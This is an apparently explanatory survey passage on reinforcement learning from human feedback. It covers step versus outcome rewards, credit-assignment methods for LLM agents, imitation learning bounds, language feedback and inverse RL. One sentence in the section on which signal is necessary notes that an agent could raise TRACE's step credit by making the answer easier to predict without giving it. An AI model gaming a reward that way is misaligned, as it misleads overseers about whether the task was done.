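One way to look for the pattern is to fit a reward for every step. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this when people only compare whole attempts. They describe an attempt by a list of counts, $x$, which records how often it took each action in each state. If $r$ lists the unknown rewards, the attempt's total reward is $r \cdot x$. Their theory assumes that people prefer the second attempt to the first with probability

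$$\tfrac{1}{2} + r \cdot (x_2 - x_1).$$

This is a straight-line substitute for the Bradley-Terry formula, and it works only while the difference in total reward stays between −½ and ½.

Suppose the shopping assistant can check a size, read a review or compare prices, and each attempt contains two of these actions. People prefer "size and review" to "price and review" 70% of the time. The review appears in both attempts and cancels out, so checking the size must be worth 0.2 more than comparing prices. If people also prefer "size and price" to "review and price" 70% of the time, checking the size is worth 0.2 more than reading a review, even though nobody judged the size check by itself.

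The full algorithm also decides which attempts to compare:

1. It keeps a probability distribution over the rewards and another over how the environment responds to actions.
2. It draws a possible reward function and a possible environment from these distributions, and calculates the best policy for them. It then repeats the draw to get a second policy.
3. It runs both policies, and a person picks the better attempt.
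4. It updates both distributions.

The random draws help when the data cannot yet separate the values of two actions. If the assistant has always read a review after checking a size, the comparisons show only the combined value of the two. The drawn rewards will then differ in how they divide that value, so an assistant following the resulting policies may try one action without the other.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero in the long run. They suggest that fitting rewards may extract more information from each comparison than adjusting the policy directly. But the method assumes that an attempt's value is the sum of its step rewards, which fails for tasks like doing the same thing in both rooms. It also stores a separate number for each action in each state, so 1,000 states with 10 actions each would require 10,000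 numbers. Christiano and colleagues' reward model applies the same idea with a neural network, which can generalise between similar states.

### Learning from a fixed set of attempts

If step rewards can be inferred from outcomes, feedback on each step may be less valuable than it seems. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed dataset of attempts and only the total reward of each. The learner chooses step rewards whose sum over each attempt matches the recorded total as closely as possible. It then gives these rewards to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that requires a reward at every step.

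Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected total, between 0 and 1, and let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be its expected total under the fitted rewards. With $n$ attempts in the dataset, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every policy is at most of order

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data does.

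Going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies the bound by 8, so keeping the bound the same takes 64 times as many attempts. That is a large increase, but it is polynomial in $H$. A cruder analysis would require the dataset to cover whole trajectories, and the number of attempts would then grow exponentially with $H$. For example, if the state contains only the step number and the dataset comes from a policy that picks one of two actions at random, any particular sequence of 20 actions has a chance of one in 1,048,576. A policy that always follows that sequence therefore has a trajectory ratio of over a million, but its $C(\pi)$ is only 2, because each action appears half the time at each step.

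Fitted rewards can be wrong at individual steps without doing harm if the errors cancel in every possible attempt. Suppose every attempt passes through the same town, with two roads in and two roads out, and the data include all four combinations. If the fitted reward for one road in is 0.3 too high, the rewards for both roads out must be 0.3 too low to keep the totals right. The reward for the other road in must then also be 0.3 too high, so the errors cancel whichever roads an attempt takes. Jia and colleagues' proof generalizes this argument, which relies on different attempts passing through the same states.

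Language models don't normally have such shared states, because their state is all the text so far, and two different openings can never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage term then becomes the trajectory ratio, and the exponential factor returns.

They prove bounds of the same form for learning from comparisons with an explicit reward model and with DPO. The DPO result assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the policy class contains the ideal policy, and that the log ratios are bounded. In this analysis, a longer horizon favors neither method, though these are only upper bounds. If $V$ is the largest possible total reward, both bounds contain the factor $Ve^{2V}$, which grows about 15,000-fold as $V$ goes from 1 to 5. If the largest total grows in proportion to task length, both bounds therefore grow exponentially with length. Comparisons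 are uninformative at that scale because people almost always pick the same attempt from a given pair.

### A value estimate as a process reward

A learner that can restart a task from the middle can get step scores another way. It takes an action, lets some policy μ finish the attempt, and records the outcome. Averaging several outcomes gives the action value $Q^\mu$, and subtracting the average outcome from that state under μ gives the advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy is a valid process reward, meaning that the policy with the highest expected sum of advantages is also the best policy for the original task, a guarantee that action values lack.

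In an invented example, going left earns 0.6 whatever happens next, while going right earns 0.7 if the next action is correct and 0 if not. The policy μ chooses at random, so its action values at the start are 0.6 for left and 0.35 for right, and its average result is 0.475.

| Path | Final reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.125 |
| Right, then correct | 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.225 |
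| Right, then wrong | 0 | 0.35 | −0.475 |

Adding up the action values counts the expected result twice and makes left look best. The sum of advantages is always the final reward minus 0.475, so it ranks the paths correctly. The policy μ does not have to be good, but someone or something must still judge the outcomes of its attempts.

### Learning while exploring

With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot choose which attempts to make. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner that can. Their main algorithm looks for a value function and a reward function that are consistent with each other and with the recorded totals, favouring pairs that promise a high result. It tries the corresponding policy, adds the new attempts to its data and repeats. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs a number of attempts of order

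$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

multiplied by a term for the size of the function classes. Coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, measures how well a single dataset could cover every policy that the learner might try, even if the learner does not have that dataset. The bound is only about $H$ times larger than the one for an established algorithm that receives a reward at every step. It assumes that the classes contain the true functions and that the value estimates can be updated without leaving a suitable class.

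Chen and colleagues found that fitting the reward before planning can fail in this setting. A wrong reward can lead the learner to a part of the environment where its attempts never reveal the error, and in the worst case no number of attempts is enough. The algorithm avoids this by choosing the two functions together.

If chance plays no part in how states change, the learner does not need a separate reward function at all. The total reward of an attempt is then

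$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q^*(s_h,a_h) - V^*(s_{h+1})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is zero after the last step. The learner can fit $Q$ directly to the recorded totals, as Hejna and Sadigh's method fits $Q$ to comparisons. Chen and colleagues' algorithm for this case requires only that the class of value functions contain the true one. They also extend the main algorithm to comparisons between new attempts and those of a reference policy, and the number of attempts grows with $H$ and ε in the same way.

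However, outcome feedback is sometimes much worse than process feedback. Chen and colleagues construct tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ features. With process feedback, an algorithm can learn a good policy for these tasks in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. With outcome feedback alone, the number of attempts any algorithm needs grows exponentially with $d$. The tasks have only two steps, so this difficulty doesn't come from their length.

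For example, a learner might have to open a safe with six dials, each with ten positions. At the first step, it sets all the dials and receives a reward equal to the share that are right. The reward at the second step brings the total to 1 for every wrong combination and 2 for the right one. A learner that sees both rewards can adjust one dial at a time and open the safe in fewer than 60 attempts, but one that sees only the total may need a million, because every wrong combination has the same total. This is consistent with the upper bound, since a dataset that covered every policy would have to include all million combinations, which makes $C_{\text{cov}}$ a million.

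Fitting step rewards to the totals would not help with the safe, because the first reward's information cancels out in the totals. The learner needs feedback on the steps themselves.

Human feedback on steps can also contain information that the outcome does not. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes work by Lightman and colleagues on a verifier, a model that estimates whether a maths solution is correct. Training the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step improved performance by about 8% compared with training it on whether the final answer was right. This does not contradict the theorems, which compare a total reward with the step rewards that add up to it. A person who marks a faulty step in a solution with the right answer is adding a judgement that the outcome does not include.

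### Direct methods for conversations

DPO can train on comparisons of whole conversations, but each training step gives every token in a conversation the same weight. If the two conversations are identical up to the third reply, the changes to the shared part cancel, and training changes only the probabilities of the later replies. Comparing conversations that share a beginning therefore helps narrow down which turns mattered.

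REFUEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), uses such branches:

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues each conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two conversations as $R$ and $R'$.
4. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the two replies at the branch.

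If $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $s$ the conversation up to the branch, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right] - (R-R')\right)^2,$$

where η controls the size of the update. With η = 1 and a score difference of 1, the better reply becomes 2.72 times as probable relative to the other. The rest of each conversation depends partly on luck, but a squared loss fits the average difference over many samples. REFUEL needs no separate value network, since the policy's own log ratios play that role. It does need a score for every finished conversation.

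Shani and colleagues, in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), replace the score with comparisons of complete conversations. Their method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, and it uses a value estimate to pass the result of a comparison back to earlier turns. In an environment with known rewards, the method was trained only on preferences but performed as well as reinforcement learning trained on the rewards. This is evidence that a long task does not need numerical rewards, although the method still estimates values.

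### Sharing credit in language agents

Many language agents work on tasks where a program can check the result, such as finding an answer on the web or buying a specified product. Experiments on these tasks isolate credit assignment because the outcome reward is given, but they do not test how well a method learns from people.

The usual baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It makes several attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

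$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Every token in the attempt gets this number. If two of eight attempts succeed, with success worth 1 and failure 0, each token in a successful attempt gets +1.73 and each token in a failed one gets −0.58. A useful search in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake that followed it.

Bayes' rule suggests one way to tell them apart:

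$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

Suppose an agent looking for an egg opens the fridge in 20% of all its attempts and in 60% of its successful ones. The ratio is 3, so success is three times as likely after opening the fridge as it is on average. Two methods from 2026 use a language model to approximate this kind of hindsight.

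**HCAPO.** Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add hindsight to GRPO as follows:

1. The agent makes a group of attempts, and a program scores the final results.
2. For each action, the method adds the successful final state to the prompt and computes the average log-probability that the same model now gives the action's tokens. It converts this average into a hindsight score.
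3. It divides the score by the average for all actions in the attempt, limits the resulting ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the discounted final reward.
4. It standardises the result within the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage, after removing any negative hindsight signals from successful attempts.

The third step departs from Bayes' rule, which would divide by the probability the agent assigned to the action before it knew the outcome. If the agent would always take an action, the true ratio is 1, because taking it gives no information about success. HCAPO may still give that action extra credit if it is more probable than the other actions. If a failed attempt has a reward of zero, multiplying by that reward removes all the differences between its steps.

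**SHARPO.** Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPO*, use hindsight to adjust the credit within failed attempts:

1. The method picks a successful attempt from the group and adds it to the prompt of a copy of the agent, called the teacher.
2. It divides each failed attempt into segments, such as a passage of reasoning or an action.
3. For each segment, it computes $\Delta$, the teacher's log-probability minus the agent's, averaged over the tokens.
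4. It reduces the penalty for segments that the teacher considers more probable and increases it for the rest.

The weight before any adjustment for length is

$$w = 2\sigma\big(\text{sign}(A)\,\Delta\big),$$

limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. If Δ is 0.3 in a failed attempt, $w$ is 0.85. The method mixes this weight with the original advantage and never changes the advantage's sign, so a useful action in a failed attempt still receives a penalty, only a smaller one.

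SHARPO also gives shorter segments more weight per token, and this adjustment can be much larger than the one from hindsight. With a mixing weight of 0.2, hindsight changes the advantage of a segment of average length by at most 4%. A segment a quarter of that length gets 60% more weight even when the teacher and the agent agree. Du and colleagues' main comparisons do not separate the two effects, so some of the improvement may come from weighting short segments more heavily, whether or not those segments helped.

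**TRACE.** Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the known correct answer instead of a successful attempt. Their agents answer research questions by searching for documents and opening them:

1. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, given everything the agent has found so far.
2. The gap $d_k$ after $k$ tool calls is minus this average, plus a small constant. A smaller gap means that the answer has become easier to predict.
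3. The credit for the next tool call is $\log(d_k/d_{k+1})$.
4. The method averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, giving later ones less weight, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. Calls near the end also receive part of the outcome advantage.

Suppose the gap starts at 4. A search that returns only links leaves it at 4, opening a document halves it to 2, a repeated search leaves it at 2, and opening a second document reduces it to 0.5. The four credits are 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.39, which add up to $\log(4/0.5)$, or 2.08. Useless calls don't change this total, so the agent cannot increase it by padding its search. The averaging in the fourth step then gives the first search a credit of 0.23 for leading to the document, but it also means that the total is only approximately unaffected by useless calls.

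The table compares each method with GRPO. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based environment, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and BrowseComp-Plus is a set of research questions about a fixed collection of documents. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly. SHARPO's mixing weight is 0.2.

| Method | Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | With step credit |
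|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| SHARPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 84.4 |
| SHARPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 75.3 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 42.6 |

HCAPO and SHARPO report different GRPO scores on ALFWorld, so their final scores are not comparable. Tan and colleagues also took their baseline scores from earlier papers, while Du and colleagues trained every method in the same setting, with three runs of each.

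Another method, GiGPO, groups attempts that pass through the same state and compares what happened next. It scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, almost as high as HCAPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tao and colleagues found that it did worse than GRPO, with 27.7% for the smaller model and 33.0% for the larger one. This difference would follow from Jia and colleagues' theory if agents return to the same state often in a small household and rarely in an open-ended search. The experiments did not test that explanation.

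### Which signal is necessary?

All three 2026 methods still rely on the final outcome. HCAPO multiplies its hindsight ratio by the final reward, and SHARPO only rescales an advantage computed from that reward. TRACE could in principle train on its step credit alone, but an agent can make the correct answer easier to predict without giving it. Tao and colleagues' results also suggest that using only step credit would be a mistake. As they increased its weight, the smaller model's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 33.6% to 35.6% and then fell to 31.1%.

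The methods differ most when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, and SHARPO's rescaling leaves them at zero. HCAPO also provides no learning signal if failure has a reward of zero. TRACE still gives credit to the tool calls that brought the agent closer to the answer, which matters most for tasks the agent almost never completes, but it needs a known answer that is short enough to score.

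A separate signal for each step helps but is not strictly necessary. GRPO does not use one, yet it raised the smaller model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2% to 30.0%, in attempts of up to 60 tool calls. TRACE's credit for individual steps added another 5.6 points.

A learned value network is not necessary either, and it can be hard to train. PPO uses one to estimate how well an attempt is going, while GRPO does not have one. In the baseline results that Tan and colleagues cite, PPO scored 80.4% on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO scored 77.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO scored only 54.4% and GRPO scored 72.8%. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but these results give no reason to think that long tasks require a value network.

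None of these experiments includes DPO or another method that trains directly on human comparisons, so they do not show whether an explicit reward model would beat direct training on the same long task. They do show that such training uses thousands of judgements. Du and colleagues' runs had 200 training steps, with 16 tasks per step and at least two attempts at each task, for a total of at least 6,400 finished attempts. A program can check them all. If the judgements came from people instead, an explicit reward model could score most of the attempts, as in Christiano and colleagues' system. The credit for each step could still come from branching, hindsight or a value estimate.

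## Can demonstrations and corrections take the place of a reward?

Someone who can do a task (the "expert") can show a machine what to do instead of scoring its attempts. Behavioural cloning applies ordinary supervised learning to these demonstrations. Each state the expert passed through becomes an input, and the action she took there becomes the correct answer. But the learner trains only on states the expert visited, and when it later acts on its own, its mistakes can lead it to states she never reached.

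### How small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in the expert's states. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case, the learner is then lost and pays 1 for that step and every later one, which makes $H-t+1$ steps. The expected extra cost is

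$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \min\{H,\; H^2\varepsilon\}.$$

When ε is 0.001, the sum is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for a task of 200 steps, so doubling the length almost quadruples the sum. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the sums would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a policy with a low error rate does worse than the expert by an amount of order $H^2\varepsilon$. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would not learn that policy, because a single demonstration in this example is enough to copy the expert perfectly. The example shows that a low error rate guarantees little, but not that cloning has to fail.

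### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It lets the learner make its mistakes during training, while the expert is there to help:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a policy to the demonstrations.
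2. The learner runs its policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action she would take in each of those states.
4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, fits a new policy and goes back to the second step.

After the last round, the learner keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps of an attempt and the expert controls the rest. Handing over one step later adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up all $H$ steps gives an extra cost of at most

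$$u H \varepsilon,$$

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. If a mistake costs at most 3, the bound for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 is 0.3. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the square returns. The guarantee also requires that some available policy have a low error rate on all the states collected.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A human gave the correct steering, and the learner was a linear function of a small image of the game. Cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching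 them. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

DAgger needs no reward because the expert labels each state with an action, but this takes much of her time. Each lap of the racing game produced about 1,000 states for her to label.

### What the expert's answers cannot fix

DAgger's guarantee starts from an error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how many demonstrations it takes to reach a good policy in the first place. Their learner stores a separate action for each of $S$ states at each time step. With $n$ demonstrations, they prove that any method can fall short of the expert by order

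$$\frac{S H^2}{n}.$$

This holds even if the learner can question the expert during its attempts. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do in a state it has never visited, or where each action would lead from there. When the expert always takes the same action in the same state, cloning already achieves this bound, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case.

Knowing how the environment responds to actions does help. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In other states, it chooses actions that make the learner reach each state about as often as the expert did in the second half. With 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound falls from 20 to 2, ignoring constants. Both bounds hold even if the learner doesn't know the reward.

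### When the horizon does not matter

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that under some conditions the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the horizon. In a simple case, the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, and the expert's policy is among the candidates. Suppose a candidate would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of attempts. The first departure always happens in a state that the expert also reaches, so demonstrations can reveal it. The chance that the candidate matches all $n$ demonstrations is $(1-p)^n$.

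With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate that matches all of them has $p$ below 1.7%. If the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, such a candidate loses less than 1.7% of $R$ on average, however long the task is.

The theorem also covers candidates that act partly at random. The learner minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that its policy gives to the expert's actions. If Π is the set of candidates and the expert is deterministic, the shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

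$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For this bound to be independent of the horizon, three conditions must hold:

1. Π contains the expert's policy.
2. The range of the total reward, $R$, does not grow with $H$. If every step can be worth up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$.
3. The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ too.

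The last two conditions explain the apparent conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues. In their setting, both $R$ and $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $H$, which gives the quadratic dependence on $H$. An expert who acts partly at random is also harder to copy. With such an expert and $R = H$, the learner needs on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations in the worst case, even if it shares parameters across steps.

Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to copy other networks of the same design, so the first condition held. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon once they rescaled the rewards. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, and the team's measurements suggest that longer sequences required a more complex expert. The first condition probably failed in the kart experiment, because a linear function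 of a small image is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering. That may be why DAgger helped so much there.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly. A learner can exactly match words or button presses, but its steering angle will almost always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves.

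The result applies to learners that produce a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For any such learner, there is a system in which its error in use over $H$ steps is at least of order $1.05^H$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert policy that keeps it stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert.

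Knowing the reward in advance would not help here, because all the systems in the proof share one cost function. The result also covers methods that infer a reward from demonstrations, as long as they do not interact further with the environment.

More complex policies can avoid the problem in these systems. In the team's simulations, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, whose randomness can vary with the state, made smaller errors, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced them further. Cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. If the system is unstable, however, exponential growth in error can be unavoidable for any learner that has only demonstrations. The results on exponential growth describe the worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking task, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth.

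### Missing reward or missing interaction?

Most of these limits come from a lack of interaction or of knowledge about the environment. The table separates them from those that information about reward would remove.

| Limit | Would information about reward help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The learner makes mistakes and leaves the expert's states. | It is not necessary. | The expert's answers in the learner's own states, if mistakes are reversible |
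| Errors grow exponentially with continuous actions. | Not without interaction. | Knowing how the system responds, more varied demonstrations or, in some systems, a more complex policy |
| The expert's behaviour is complicated in ways that hardly matter. | Yes, if the learner can also interact. | In some tasks, the expert's answers in later states |
| The expert's behaviour is not the best. | Yes. | Comparisons or other judgements of quality |

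The third row comes from a two-step task that Foster and colleagues constructed. The expert's behaviour is random and complicated, so copying it takes many demonstrations. A learner that sees the expert's action values in the states the learner visits can find an equally good policy in a few attempts. Adding the same values to a fixed set of demonstrations does not help, and neither does asking the expert only for actions. In this task, the learner needs both interaction and information about reward.

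A language model can train on its own text without a human judge. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several eight-token continuations of a text, and a frozen copy of the model converts each into a list of features. A continuation scores higher if its features resemble those of the real text and lower if they resemble those of the other continuations, which discourages the model from always writing the same thing. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to score higher.

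On a coding benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way did at least as well as one trained with a reward for correct code. It also became better at predicting real text, while the other model became worse. The method maximises a numerical reward too, but that reward measures only resemblance to the demonstrations.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

The guarantees for copying an expert bound how far the learner falls short, so at best they show that it will do as well as the expert. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that imitation learning is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

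Suppose a trainer always leads the virtual dog along the safe eight-step route. She may like that route best, or she may not have noticed the six-step detour. Her demonstrations look the same either way, but a few comparisons of the two routes are likely to reveal her preference. Given the penalties for steps and green tiles, the dog can find the detour by planning, even if nobody has taken it. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot likewise learned backflips from comparisons, without a demonstration.

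A policy trained to copy an expert can occasionally outperform her by removing her random mistakes. If she takes the right action 90% of the time at each of ten steps, she completes the task without a mistake 35% of the time. A policy that always takes her most common action never makes a mistake, provided that action is the best one. If the rare action is instead a shortcut that she seldom remembers, the policy never takes it, and we cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which case applies. Minimising the log loss preserves both mistakes and shortcuts, because the policy learns to take each action as often as she does.

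### Corrections in words

Corrections can also be sentences, such as a comment that a summary leaves out the main character's motivation. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study an agent that acts, reads a reply and never sees its reward. The agent considers many hypotheses, which are possible descriptions of the task. The theory makes three main assumptions:

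1. The agent can work out the reward of any action under a given hypothesis.
2. It has a verifier, which checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with a reply.
3. The replies are unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one.

For example, suppose the agent bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If it bets on heads and the reply is "match", the verifier rules out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. A reply that the coin seems to favour tails could give the agent more information.

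Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the replies to the earlier ones. They calculate this for a task with $L$ hidden steps and $K$ options per step. The safe has the same structure, with $L = 6$ dials and $K = 10$ positions per dial. The last column of the table shows how many bits of information the first reply gives on average if every combination is equally likely. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

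| Reply | Order of difficulty | For the safe | Information in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole combination is right (the reward) | $K^L$ | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits |
| Which dial is the first wrong one | $KL$ | 60 | 0.5 bits |
| The right position for the first wrong dial | $L$ | 6 | 3.7 bits |
| The whole combination (a demonstration) | 1 | 1 | 19.9 bits |

Words therefore carry far more information than a reward that is almost always zero. But a reward equal to the share of dials that are right, as in the earlier example, is about as useful as a reply naming the first wrong dial. Random text is useless as feedback and makes the difficulty infinite, although under suitable assumptions language feedback is never harder to learn from than the reward.

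Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, whose total shortfall over $T$ attempts grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. At that rate, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many attempts. In a practical version, a language model proposes several hypotheses and checks them itself. This version outperformed ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper.

Under the first assumption, the agent must be able to calculate a reward, although it never observes one. Language replaces the reward as feedback, but the theory still represents the goal as a reward function.

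An agent may also misread a reply. The method in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tests each proposal it extracts from feedback before relying on it. On a recommendation task, it succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts and 86% within 60, compared with 42% and 48% for the best prompting methods. Testing made it more robust to misreadings, provided that it could reliably detect false proposals.

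### Training a model to answer as if it had read the feedback

Feedback in a prompt improves the next answer but does not change the policy. In self-distillation, the model trains on what it can do with the feedback, so that it later does better without it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a version with two answers:

1. The model answers a question and receives a critique.
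2. With the question, the first answer and the critique in its prompt, the same model writes a second answer.
3. Training adjusts the model to produce such second answers when it sees only the question.

Suppose the model answers 10% of questions correctly at first and 50% after a critique. If it learned to copy its second answers perfectly, it would get 50% right on the first attempt, even though nobody had demonstrated a solution. The critic only has to say something that helps the model solve the problem, and doesn't have to be able to solve it. Self-distillation can therefore make a model better than its critic, while copying the critic's own answers probably would not.

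The procedure resembles DAgger, except that the expert is the model itself with extra information. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) develops this connection and finds two faults in existing self-distillation methods. Their objectives do not guarantee that the expected reward rises with each update. Their token-by-token training can also miss the later consequences of an early choice, which may look reasonable by itself but lead to a line of reasoning that the model cannot finish.

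The paper's alternative, DistIL, trains the model to match the version with feedback, its teacher, while accounting for those later consequences. The paper proves that the model improves steadily towards a teacher that is better on average, and reports strong results in scientific reasoning, coding and hard mathematics. If the critiques are misleading, the teacher may be no better than the student, and there would be no reason to expect copying it to help. Checking whether the teacher is better requires some measure of success, such as a test of the final answer or a person's judgement.

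## Is a reward needed when the environment changes?

A policy learned from demonstrations or corrections contains actions that suited the environment where people gave that feedback. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer the reward function behind an expert's behaviour. They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

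### A maze with a locked door

Suppose a maze is a looped corridor of 21 cells, with a door between each cell and the next. One cell is the goal, and the others are numbered 1 to 20 in order, so cells 1 and 20 are next to the goal. The reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, so anyone who knows where the goal is can write down the whole reward function. The best policy has a direction for each of the other 20 cells. In cells 1 to 10, the agent heads for the goal by way of cell 1, and in cells 11 to 20, by way of cell 20.

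Now someone locks the door between cell 1 and the goal. As when a wall blocked the dog's detour, the reward function stays the same, but 10 of the policy's 20 directions now lead to a locked door.

The reward function does not tell the agent where to go instead. For that, the agent needs a map of the changed maze and a way to plan:

1. Give the goal a distance of 0.
2. Give each cell with an unlocked door to the goal a distance of 1, each remaining cell with an unlocked door to one of those a distance of 2, and so on.
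3. In every cell, move to the neighbour with the smallest distance.

When the door is locked, cell 1's distance rises from 1 to 20, and the agent turns around. An agent without a map could learn the new route by trial and error, using the reward to score its attempts. The reward is shorter than the policy only because the map and the planner contain the rest of the information.

Economists have the same problem when they predict people's behaviour. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a model of past decisions can fail when the government changes its policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this as a reason to look for the specific rewards that people face.

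A policy can also handle the locked door if its input includes the map. A network trained on many layouts might learn to turn round without a separate planner. Does an agent that adapts this well still have a reward function in some sense?

### What choices between lotteries reveal

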